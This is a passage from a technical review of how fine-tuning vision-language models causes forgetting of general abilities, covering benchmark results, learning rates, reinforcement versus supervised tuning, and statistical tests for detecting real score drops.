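| Feed-forward blocks, down matrices frozen | −2.1 | −8.7 | −4.6 |
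| Attention projections | −0.6 | −7.7 | +0.6 |

The LLaVA-OneVision figures are averages over three task orders, and the others come from one order. Training only the vision encoder raised LLaVA-OneVision's score on each new skill by an average of 9.6 points but lowered its score on the general benchmarks by 10.8.

Attention-only training is a good default, but it isn't always safe. With this method, LLaVA-NeXT's score on charts fell from 69.2% to 49.4%, while its SEED-Bench score rose from 58.5% to 60.2%.

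### Robot control

A VLM that controls a robot has to turn a picture and an instruction into movements, and the usual way of writing those movements looks nothing like ordinary text. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, ran 12 benchmarks on several robot models and on the VLMs behind some of them. These are the results on five of the tests, in percent except for MME:

| Model | MME | MMBench, English | MMBench, Chinese | MMMU | TextVQA |
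|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic (base model) | 1456.6 | 66.2 | 55.7 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| OpenVLA, tuned from Prismatic | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 26.3 | 0 |
| ECoT, tuned from Prismatic | 0 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 26.6 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-12B (base model) | 1182.3 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 46.0 | 68.9 |
| VLM2VLA, tuned from Gemma-3-12B | 1391.7 | 68.5 | 67.6 | 42.7 | 64.9 |
| π0.5 (base model not listed) | 1061.9 | 6.8 | 0.3 | 24.0 | 10.0 |

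OpenVLA represents movements with tokens that its base model almost never uses. ECoT is a variant that writes out some reasoning before it moves. Both scored zero on MME, which means the scorer could not read their replies. These zeros, like TwinBrainVLA's 0.04% on POPE, are weak evidence of what the models could still see. OpenVLA's 43.0% on the Chinese MMBench is hard to believe because it scored zero on the same questions in English. The 43.0% may be a scoring fault or a misprint.

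For its own model, VLM2VLA, the team rewrote the movements in the robot data as ordinary text, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres, and trained the model with LoRA. Even before training, Gemma gave these descriptions a much higher probability than rarely used tokens. After training, VLM2VLA lost 8.4 points on the English MMBench and 11.1 on OCRBench, a test of reading text.

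Gemma-3-12B's MME score rose by 209 points after robot training, but better vision is unlikely to be the cause. Before the training, the smaller Gemma-3-4B had scored slightly higher than Gemma-3-12B on MME, though much lower on MMBench. This suggests that something other than perception, perhaps the wording of replies, was holding down Gemma-3-12B's score.

To find out whether LoRA or the rewritten data had protected the model, Hancock and colleagues trained a second version in which rare tokens replaced the digits in the movements. It scored 70.9% on the English MMBench, slightly better than VLM2VLA, so they credit LoRA with most of the protection. But when a real robot was told to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%. The second version was worse at using its general knowledge to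 control the robot, although its benchmark scores suggested it had kept that knowledge.

π0.5, a robot model trained on a mix of robot and general data, scored 6.8% on MMBench. The table doesn't show how much it lost, because the comparison leaves out its base model, but 6.8% is very low for any VLM that still answers in the expected form. MolmoAct, another robot model trained on mixed data, scored 55.1%.

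### Is forgetting mostly a matter of learning rate?

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, argue that researchers have overstated the threat. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, by choosing among four names. Training took about 80,000 updates of 16 examples each, or roughly 1.3 million examples. They then tested the model on MMMU and VMCBench, two sets of multiple-choice questions that involve different images and different kinds of question:

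| Part trained | Learning rate | Accuracy on ImageNet task | Change on MMMU and VMCBench, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 91.56% | −33.64 |
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁶ | 91.37% | −1.51 |
| Language model, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.08% | −2.97 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁵ | 91.08% | −2.76 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 90.96% | +0.49 |
| Connector | 10⁻⁶ | 86.86% | +0.05 |

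Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed almost all of the 34-point loss and lowered the score on the new task by only 0.19 points. A lower learning rate is therefore the obvious thing to try first when a tuned model fails a regression check. The result held up fairly well elsewhere: at low learning rates, the same model lost less than a point after training on microscope images or surgical video, and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points after training on ImageNet.

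ImageWikiQA was the one clear exception. It asks questions about ImageNet photographs that require outside knowledge, such as where an animal lives. Even at the low learning rate, accuracy fell from 53.35% to 42.95%. The column for this case, familiar images with new questions, is probably mislabelled in the paper's main results table. It lists a gain of 1.06 points, which matches the change for new images with a familiar question.

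To see what had gone wrong, Li and colleagues replaced one of the wrong options in each question with the name of the object in the picture. For a question about where a particular bird lives, for example, one option was now the bird's name. The base model got 42.05% of these questions right and the tuned model only 5.55%. The tuned model had learned to pick the object's name regardless of the question. Replacing half of the ImageNet examples with LLaVA's general instruction data largely fixed this, while accuracy on the ImageNet task stayed within about one point.

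One weakness in the case that forgetting is overstated is that every question in training and testing asked for a single letter. The team did this to keep formatting from affecting the scores, but it also let the model practise the test's answer format throughout training, so the model had little chance to lose it. A model trained to give numbers, coordinates or robot movements doesn't get this practice.

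Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their bird task was also multiple-choice classification, and training LLaVA-OneVision on it alone caused no general loss. The serious losses came from the counting and clock tasks. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, because a short run of multiple-choice training is fairly safe in both.

The studies also used different learning rates. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision's language model at 5 × 10⁻⁶, halfway between the two rates in the ImageNet study, and Qwen2.5-VL at 2 × 10⁻⁵, twice the higher of those rates. A lower rate might well have prevented Qwen2.5-VL's collapse after training on counting, but Zhu and colleagues did not try one. The bird data had about 6,000 examples, so the ImageNet run was more than 200 times as long. That may be why a rate of 10⁻⁵ did so much harm in the ImageNet study even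 though the answer format never changed.

### Supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, so the model learns to reproduce answers someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. Several recent papers claim that this causes less forgetting.

The usual method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. A program gives each answer i a reward r_i and calculates its advantage:

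A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question. Supervised training would still push the model towards the correct answer, however unlikely the model was to produce it.

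In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks in sequence, changing all the weights. Supervised training lowered its MMMU score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it from the same starting score to 54.2%. They attribute the difference to the way reinforcement learning skips questions that are too hard for the model.

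The comparison has a serious flaw because supervised training used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and reinforcement learning used 10⁻⁶. Li and colleagues found that the same tenfold reduction cut the loss from 34 points to 1.5 in a smaller model of the same family. The learning rate could therefore explain some or all of the 12-point loss on MMMU.

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, compares supervised training with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL while varying the learning rate and the length of training. It uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the image sets from the EMT study. GRPO consistently caused little forgetting. With supervised training, the result depended heavily on the settings, and high learning rates improved performance on the trained task but ruined it on the other. Reinforcement learning therefore seems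 less sensitive to these settings, but the results are also good evidence that careful settings can make supervised training cause much less forgetting.

To look for damage inside the vision encoder, the researchers in the same study tuned Qwen2-VL on a spatial task with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, then removed and retrained each model's encoder. After retraining, the encoder from the supervised model was still worse than the original, while the one from the GRPO model was about as good. This is some of the better evidence that fine-tuning can do lasting harm to a model's vision, beyond changing the form of its answers.

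Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning helps. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) studied text-only models and concluded that the main cause is training on the model's own answers. The model was already likely to give those answers before fine-tuning, so it has to change less. They found that the main reason was not the KL penalty, which discourages output probabilities that differ from the original model's.

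*CFA* (2026) tests ways of preventing forgetting in models such as Qwen3-VL-2B, and its results are less clear-cut. In one set of experiments, the average of ten general scores was about 28% after supervised training, 31% after plain GRPO and 48% after GRPO with a KL penalty. In another set, the average was about 47% without the penalty and 45% with it. Whether the penalty is needed probably depends on the task.

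*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier claims about reinforcement learning rest on outdated or narrow benchmarks, and reports severe forgetting after standard reinforcement learning on newer reasoning tasks. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of robot models, reinforcement learning preserved earlier skills only when combined with LoRA and a large pretrained model. Teams that use reinforcement learning therefore need the same regression check as everyone else.

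### What protects a model, and how papers measure it

Methods for reducing forgetting are hard to compare across papers because the models and data differ. Zhu and colleagues make it easier by running several of them on LLaVA-OneVision with the same sequence of five skills. These are the average scores at the end, in percent:

| Method | Five new skills | Eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.9 | 76.4 |
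| Feed-forward blocks, no protection | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 71.0 | 75.9 |
| Weight averaging | 70.3 | 75.9 |
| Mixture of experts | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| LoRA | 60.8 | 72.2 |
| Attention projections only | 66.6 | 76.5 |
| Feed-forward blocks, down matrices frozen | 73.4 | 76.2 |

Learning without Forgetting penalizes the model when its output probabilities on the new examples drift from those of a frozen copy made before the current task. It needs no old data, but running the copy cuts training speed by nearly half. The mixture of experts keeps each original feed-forward block, adds a trainable copy and learns how much to use each.

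Weight averaging happens after training and costs almost nothing:

final weights = (1 − β) × base weights + β × tuned weights

With β = 0.3, the final weights are 70% base model and 30% tuned model. The team chose this value by comparing the results of five, so its score is slightly inflated. Still, anyone who has kept the base model can try this mix on a model they have already tuned, without retraining.

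Surprisingly, LoRA learned less than the other methods and lost slightly more general performance than unprotected training of the same layers. Its SEED-Bench score was 72.4% both before and after training, while its score on documents fell from 87.1% to 74.1%. LoRA restricts the form of the weight changes, but they can still have a large effect on the outputs. That may be why it protected this model poorly even though it protected VLM2VLA well.

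Papers on forgetting also use different measures of retention, and some of these don't compare the tuned model with the base model at all. Lai and colleagues use a common one, the forgetting measure. For each task in the training sequence, it subtracts the best score the model reached after learning the task from its score at the end, and then averages the differences:

FM = (1/T) × Σ (final score on task i − best score on task i)

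Their supervised model had an FM of −10.4 points over seven tasks. The last task contributes zero because the model has had no time to forget it, so the average loss on the other six was about 12 points. FM covers only the tasks in the training sequence, so it doesn't measure losses on MMBench or POPE. It can also be negative when the model is still better than it was at the start. When Zhu and colleagues trained all of LLaVA-OneVision's weights, its accuracy on birds rose from 53.7% to 90.7%, then fell to 86.9% by the end. That is a loss of 3.8 points by this measure, although the model finished 33 points above the base model.

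Li and colleagues report similar figures for a sequence of five specialist subjects. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each subject and merged it into the model's weights before starting the next. After all five, the model scored 77.2% on satellite images, the first subject, compared with 26.8% for the standard LoRA method. This shows that their model kept its new skills, but a user who also needs it to read receipts would have to test that separately.

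Another common measure is the share of the base model's score that survives fine-tuning. Hancock and colleagues say that VLM2VLA keeps more than 85% of its base model's performance, and this holds on each of their 12 benchmarks. But 85% retention on OCRBench means a fall from 75.0% to 63.9%, which many users would notice. The percentage also includes points a model can get by guessing. If a base model scores 66% on SEED-Bench and the tuned model guesses every answer, scoring about 24%, its retention is still 36%. Reporting the difference in points on each benchmark, alongside the base score, avoids these problems.

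## Telling a real drop from noise

Many published losses are a point or less, which is small enough to arise by chance. *Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) criticizes evaluations of VLMs for relying on single scores and overlooking how much those scores vary. Most of the statistical methods for handling this variation are decades old, and a tester who has saved both models' answers already has the data to use them.

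### The standard error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have used. A different sample would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. If every answer is either right or wrong,

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 87% on 3,000 questions, which is a typical result for one setting of POPE, the standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 3,000) = 0.0061, or about 0.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 85.8% to 88.2%.

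Treating POPE's 3,000 questions as a random sample from a larger pool is an assumption, since the pool is hypothetical and nobody drew the photographs from it at random. Without an assumption like this, the score would describe only those 3,000 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that such a score is fine for a driving test with a published list of questions. But a regression check is meant to show whether the model can still recognise objects in general, so the choice of questions matters.

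The standard error accounts only for chance, not for errors that would recur in any sample, such as POPE's wrong labels or a badly chosen scoring rule. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing only the rule for extracting answers from a text model's replies raised the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 23.2% to 56.6%.

### Comparing the two models question by question

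The simplest way to compare two scores is to combine their standard errors. If both are 0.61 points, the standard error of the difference is √(0.61² + 0.61²) = 0.86 points. The difference is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or 1.7 points. A gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally good.

This calculation treats the scores as if they came from two separate sets of questions. In a regression check, both models answer the same questions, and they mostly get the same ones wrong. An unusually difficult sample lowers both scores, so much of the variation cancels out in the difference. A paired test accounts for this by using only the questions on which the two models' results differ.

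McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, is the standard paired test for right-or-wrong answers. It needs two counts: lost answers, which went from right to wrong, and gained answers, which went from wrong to right. If fine-tuning had no overall effect, a changed answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the counts depart from an even split:

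z = (lost − gained) / √(lost + gained)

Here are two imaginary tuned models, A and B, on 3,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost answers | 70 | 150 |
| Gained answers | 50 | 130 |
| Fall in accuracy | 0.67 points | 0.67 points |
| Share of answers that changed | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Standard error of the fall | 0.37 points | 0.56 points |
| z | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| p-value, two-sided | 0.07 | 0.23 |
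| 95% interval for the fall | −0.05 to 1.38 | −0.43 to 1.76 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if fine-tuning had no overall effect. Neither drop is significant at 5%, but the evidence of a real drop is stronger for model A, because a net loss of 20 answers is less likely to occur by chance among 120 changed answers than among 280.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a one-sided version of the test, which looks only for a drop. With that version, Model A's p-value is about 0.04, so the same result becomes significant. Either version is defensible, but the tester has to choose one before seeing the answers.

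Their own experiments show how much pairing can help. Compressing part of the working memory of Llama-3.1 8B, a text model, lowered its accuracy over 25,282 questions by 0.79 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of about 0.44 points, which is too large for the drop to be significant. Pairing reduces the standard error to 0.19 points and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.00002.

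### How many answers change by chance

Model B has the same net loss as model A but more than twice as many changed answers, so its behaviour has changed much more than the net loss indicates. On POPE, one possible cause is a shift towards answering yes, which makes the model right more often about objects that are present and wrong more often about objects that are absent. Another is that the model has become better at recognising some objects and worse at recognising others. Sorting the changed answers by correct label and by object would help distinguish these causes.

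Lost and gained correct answers often cancel out in the accuracy score. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed text models and their originals, each on one task. The typical share of changed answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. The two models had identical scores in 145 comparisons, but some answers had changed in 128 of these. In the most extreme case, out of 198 questions, the compressed model missed 34 that the original had answered correctly and correctly answered 34 that the original had missed.

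Some answers change between runs of the same model. Kübler and colleagues reran Llama-3.1 8B with the same command, with different software and on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, because tiny rounding errors can change which word a model produces. Changes at that rate would account for between a third and two thirds of model A's changed answers. One-word replies may well be more stable than the longer ones in their tests, so the best way to measure this noise is to run the base model twice on the benchmark itself.

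In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test. Kaplan also fine-tuned text models on increasing shares of harmful advice to see how small a change the method could detect. A VLM team could do something similar by running the base model on slightly blurred images. If the regression check misses the damage from blurring, it would probably miss a similar loss from fine-tuning.

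A second run of the same model can't replace the standard error. Both runs use the same questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how much the score depends on which questions the benchmark's makers picked.

Kübler and colleagues also warn against treating every changed answer as damage. Two compressed versions of Llama-3.1 8B changed about 9% of their answers, but only one of them lost accuracy, which is a good reason not to fail a model for changed answers alone. But someone who relies on the model for a particular kind of question needs to know which answers it now gets wrong, even if gains elsewhere offset them in the total score.

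Greedy decoding removes most of the randomness from a model's replies, but it can hide large changes in the model. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 95% to 55%, the score stays the same, while a fall from 51% to 49% counts as a lost answer. Miller advises against lowering the randomness just to reduce noise, and prefers to use the probability of the correct answer as the score. In an example with one-word answers and evenly spread difficulty, this gives a third of the variance of greedy decoding. For POPE, the tester could record the probability of the correct answer, "yes" or "no", and average the differences between the two models on each question. Greedy scores are still useful for comparison with published results.

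### Lost and gained answers after further training

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted lost and gained answers for almost 30 combinations of text model and further training, on 12 benchmarks. They argue that averages are misleading because facts are not interchangeable. A model that learns the name of one US president hasn't made up for forgetting another. They define

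forgetting F = lost answers / all questions

backward transfer BT = gained answers / all questions

so the change in accuracy is BT − F. Model A has an F of 2.3% and a BT of 1.7%, while model B's are 5.0% and 4.3%.

Some lost answers were only lucky guesses in the first place. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the k options. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as lucky ones. A model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions gets 20% wrong, so another 20 / 3 = 6.7% must be lucky guesses, and it really knows about 73.3% of the answers. If the guesses before and after training are independent, the share of answers lost by luck alone is

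F_chance = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

They subtract this from F, and set the result to zero if it is negative. The correction for BT is the same size.

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 10%, and F_chance is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30 = 0.02, so corrected forgetting is 8%. The paper gives "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula.

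The correction is much larger for yes/no questions. For model A it is 0.13 × 0.137 = 1.8%, or about 53 of the 3,000 questions. That would account for all 50 gained answers and three quarters of the 70 lost ones. But the formula assumes that guesses are independent, which is doubtful here. A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so if the base model answers yes when its confidence is low, the tuned model will often do the same. The formula probably removes too much as a result. MMBench hardly needs the correction, because a guess rarely passes CircularEval.

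These are some of the corrected results:

| Further training | Resulting model | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large collection of code | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Large collection of mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.2% | 11.0% |
| Small set of reasoning examples | s1.1-7B | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| Large set of code reasoning | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7% | 6.7% |
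| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | INTELLECT-2 (32B) | 1.3% | 1.4% |

After training on code, the model lost about one answer in 13 but gained almost as many, so the difference between the two columns is small. The losses and gains were also in different subjects. Training Qwen2.5-7B to follow instructions gained 19.0% of answers in mathematics but lost 16.5% in a category called culture, which covers sports and films.

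Harmon and colleagues conclude that common training methods mostly cause low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had suggested, and that larger models usually forget less. Forgetting was least predictable after heavy training on reasoning, ranging from 1.3% to 28.8%. Some of the worst results were partly format failures, such as when models trained on code put their answers inside a program. Averaging the old and new weights did not reliably help these text models, although it worked well for LLaVA-OneVision in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

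The models answered with some randomness, so part of the measured forgetting is noise that the guessing formula may not remove. Harmon and colleagues think training left INTELLECT-2 largely unchanged, so its almost equal losses and gains, both a little over 1%, give a rough idea of how large this noise is. Results for smaller models are probably noisier because their answers are less certain.

### Questions that share an image

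The tests so far assume that each question is independent evidence. But POPE has six questions for each photograph in a setting, and MME has two for each image. A tuned model that misreads one photograph can get several questions wrong, and the ordinary formula treats these errors as independent.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat the image as the unit. Count each lost answer as −1, each gained answer as +1 and each unchanged answer as 0, then add these up within each image. When the average change is small,

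SE ≈ √(sum over images of (image total)²) / n

If model A's 120 changed answers all come from different images, the clustered standard error is the same 0.37 points as before. If they come from 60 images, each with two losses or two gains, it rises to √(60 × 4) / 3,000 = 0.52 points, and z falls from 1.83 to 1.29. In Miller's tests on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one.

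Clustering by photograph can also make the standard error smaller. A model that says yes more often after fine-tuning may gain one correct answer and lose another on the same photograph, and the two changes cancel in that photograph's total. Clustering also prevents the "yes" questions that POPE repeats across its three settings from counting as new evidence when a tester combines the settings.

MME's score is easy to handle this way because it is 100 times the average of a score for each image: 2 if both answers are right, 0.5 if one is and 0 if neither is. Suppose that, out of 30 counting images, the tuned model drops from two right answers to one on four images, rises from one to two on a fifth, and scores the same as the base model on the rest. The total score falls by 15 points, but the standard error of the fall is 11 points, so a drop this large could still be noise.

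F1, POPE's main score, has no such simple formula, so the usual method is a bootstrap. It draws 500 photographs at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps all the questions and both models' answers for each one. It then calculates the difference in F1 between the models, repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *lmms-eval*, the toolkit from Zhang and colleagues, can compute clustered standard errors, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for similar comparisons between language models.

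### One training run or several

Fine-tuning usually involves chance too. A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different models. A paired test between the base model and one tuned model is enough for a team deciding whether to release that tuned model, but it doesn't show that the training method reliably preserves the base model's abilities.

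*Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026) reports paired bootstrap intervals for a VLM method on sets of 1,000 records, and most of the intervals lie above zero. Unusually, it also states that they cover only one training seed and don't account for several records sharing an image.

Singh compared two compression methods that each use a small, randomly chosen sample of text to adjust the model. In five of eight comparisons, changing the sample alone reversed which method scored higher.

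To support a claim about a training method, researchers should repeat the training with several seeds and report the drop for each. Even if all the seeds agreed perfectly, the choice of test questions would still leave uncertainty, because every run answers the same ones. In *BanglishDepYT* (2026), a study of text classifiers, extra training improved the results consistently across seeds. But on a test set of 150 comments, one run got 17 more answers right and nine that had been right wrong. The p-value was 0.17, so the paper concludes that the test did not establish an improvement.

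### Many abilities, many false alarms

MMBench reports 20 abilities. If a tester checks each one at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Checking several checkpoints or benchmarks raises that chance further. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues that rankings of several models need both question-level pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

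The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 abilities, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. The correction also makes real losses harder to detect. On an ability with 125 questions and no gained answers, six lost answers (a fall of 4.8 points) are significant in an uncorrected two-sided test, but the corrected threshold requires ten (a fall of 8 points).

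Kübler and colleagues suggest three ways to combine tests. Their pooled test adds up all the lost and gained answers, and works best when the damage is spread across many tasks. Their max-drop test is better at finding damage to a single ability. It compares the largest z among the abilities with simulations that label each changed answer a loss or a gain by coin toss. Fisher's method, which combines the separate p-values, is a compromise between the two.

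The pooled test and the max-drop test can give different results. One compressed model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, with a pooled p-value of 0.21, but its max-drop p-value was 0.014. That may be a real loss on one task. However, the model was one of ten tested variants of the same original, and ten independent tests of unchanged models would produce at least one p-value that low about one time in eight.

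A sensible plan for a regression check is to name the two or three abilities that matter most before running the test. An unexpected drop in any other ability is then a reason to retest it on new questions, because it was singled out based on its results on the old ones.

### Setting a margin in advance

A drop can be real without being statistically significant. Model A's fall is not significant in the two-sided test, but its interval includes a loss of 1.38 points. Using fewer questions would widen the interval and make the test even less likely to detect a real loss, so a team could pass every check just by using too few.

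To show that a model is still good enough, the tester needs a margin, the largest acceptable drop. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends choosing the margin before the run, calculating the 95% interval for the difference, and accepting the model only if the whole interval is on the safe side of the margin. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. With a margin of 1.5 points, model A passes because its loss is probably no more than 1.38 points. Model B had the same measured drop but fails because its loss could be as high as 1.76 points.

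With a margin of one point, model A fails too, although the test hasn't shown that it got worse. Such inconclusive results are common. Using a two-point margin and a 90% interval, Singh found neither a significant difference nor equivalence in 69% of comparisons for older compressed models and 78% for newer ones. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none was based on a numerical margin set in advance.

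The number of questions needed depends on how many answers change:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × share of changed answers / margin²

This formula gives the number of questions needed for a model with no true loss to have an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 90% interval. Singh uses it for a two-sided test, which must also rule out a large gain, and the chance of passing that test is only about 60%. For a one-point margin, the formula requires about 2,500 questions if 4% of answers change, as with model A, and about 5,800 if 9.3% change, as with model B. Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed.

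The margin for treating two scores as equivalent should depend on how large a drop users can tolerate. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, used a margin of ten points between the two languages. Four models had statistically significant differences of up to 4.8 points, which the paper still counts as equivalent. A ten-point margin may be reasonable for comparing languages, but few teams would accept a loss that large from fine-tuning.

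*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports the smallest margin that the data support instead of choosing one. For model A, that margin is 1.38 points, using the 95% interval. Readers can then judge the result against their own needs, but a team deciding whether to release a model still has to set its limit beforehand, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the test produces.

Teams can also set a separate margin for each important ability. If the model has to pass every test, they don't need to correct for multiple comparisons, because a model with an unacceptable loss in one ability must still pass that ability's test. But adding tests makes a harmless model more likely to fail at least one.

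Small subsets are the main obstacle to telling a real drop from noise. SEED-Bench has only 85 questions on text recognition, so at 80% accuracy the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 85) = 4.3 points. Comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning, question by question, reduces the uncertainty. But if 10% of the answers switch between right and wrong, equally in each direction, the 95% interval for the change in score still extends to a loss of 6.7 points. At that rate of change, it would take about 1,550 questions to show that text recognition has fallen by less than two points, so a team that depends on it needs a larger test.

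## How a steady average can hide a lost ability

SEED-Bench has only 85 questions about reading text in images, too few to measure a small loss or to change the benchmark's total much. Papers usually report totals, so a tuned model can lose an ability completely while its published score barely changes.

### How much each ability counts

A benchmark's total is a weighted sum of its ability scores:

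S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_k s_k

Here s_i is the score on ability i and w_i is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. If fine-tuning changes each ability score by Δ_i, the total changes by

ΔS = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_kΔ_k

A loss on one ability affects the total only in proportion to that ability's weight. When the total is the share of all questions answered correctly, the weight is the share of questions that test the ability. If 1% of the questions test an ability, losing it can lower the total by at most one percentage point, even if the model goes from getting all of those questions right to getting all of them wrong.

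These weights have little to do with what users need. SEED-Bench weights each dimension by the number of questions that ended up in it, and Li and colleagues said they would even out the numbers later. Liu and colleagues tried to give each of MMBench's 20 abilities roughly the same number of questions. MME gives every subtask a maximum of 200 points, whether it has 20 images or 200.

### One lost ability on four benchmarks

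Suppose a company fine-tunes a VLM on product photographs that contain no writing, and the tuned model can no longer read text in images. Its accuracy on multiple-choice reading questions falls from 80% to 30%, and on MME's yes/no reading questions it now gives the same answer every time. If nothing else changes, the totals move as follows:

| Benchmark | Reading questions | Change in reading score | Change in total |
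|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 85 of 19,242 | −50 points | −0.22 points |
| SEED-Bench, images only | 85 of 14,233 | −50 points | −0.30 points |
| MMBench | About 125 of 3,217 | −50 points | −1.9 points |
| MME | 40 of 2,374 | From 185 to 50, out of 200 | −135 of 2,800, or 4.8% of the maximum |
| POPE | None | – | 0 |

The MME row starts from 185 because that was GPT-4V's text-reading score, the best in the comparison by Fu and colleagues. The MMBench row uses 125 questions, the minimum for an ability. With the average of 161 questions, the fall would be 2.5 points.

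On SEED-Bench, the loss is about 42 answers. If fine-tuning also changes 4% of all answers (about 770) for other reasons, equally in both directions, a net loss of 42 gives a z of only 1.5, so the total score shows no significant drop. Scored separately, the 85 reading questions would give a z above 6, so even a subset this small is enough to detect a collapse.

MMBench's six group scores can still hide the loss of a single ability. MMBench groups text reading with locating objects, recognising attributes and identifying celebrities. If these four abilities have about the same number of questions, a 50-point fall in text reading lowers the group score by only about 12 points, which a reader could mistake for a general weakening of perception.

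A model that could no longer read text in images would also do worse on MME's calculation, translation and code subtasks, which require reading too. If a model with GPT-4V's scores fell to 50 on each of these and on OCR, it would lose 360 points, or 12.9% of the maximum. But many papers leave out the cognition total, which contains all of these subtasks except OCR. The perception total would fall by only 135 points.

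*Improving MLLM's Document Image Machine Translation via Synchronously Self-reviewing Its OCR Proficiency* (2025) reports this kind of loss in VLMs fine-tuned to translate the text in pictures of documents. Two supervised methods made the models much worse at transcribing text, both in documents and in photographs of everyday scenes, even though translating a page requires reading it. Having the model review its own reading during training largely prevented the loss. In Zhu and colleagues' LoRA experiment, performance on documents also dropped sharply, but SEED-Bench did not detect it.

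Giving every ability the same weight would make such losses more visible. If SEED-Bench averaged its 12 dimensions equally, the same 50-point fall would lower the average by 4.2 points instead of 0.22. But equal weights also magnify the noise in small subsets. In MME, the first mistake on an image lowers the score by 7.5 points in text reading, which has 20 images, but by 0.75 points in scenes, which has 200.

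### When the scoring rule leaves an ability out

The way a tester scores answers can also give an ability no weight. *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* reports an extreme case with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both generates images and answers questions about them. The team trained it with LoRA on Welsh text, then continued training the same adapter on anime-style pictures. Between these two stages, POPE accuracy went from 87.0% to 87.3% and the score on a sample of MME went from 1131 to 1119, so anyone checking only those two scores would have passed the model.

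However, the model could no longer write. When asked to continue an English sentence, it produced only blank space. Its perplexity on ordinary English text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, rose from 12.2 to 229.8. The benchmark scores didn't show this because the team scored answers by likelihood, which doesn't require the model to write anything. If the team had scored written replies, the POPE score would probably have collapsed.

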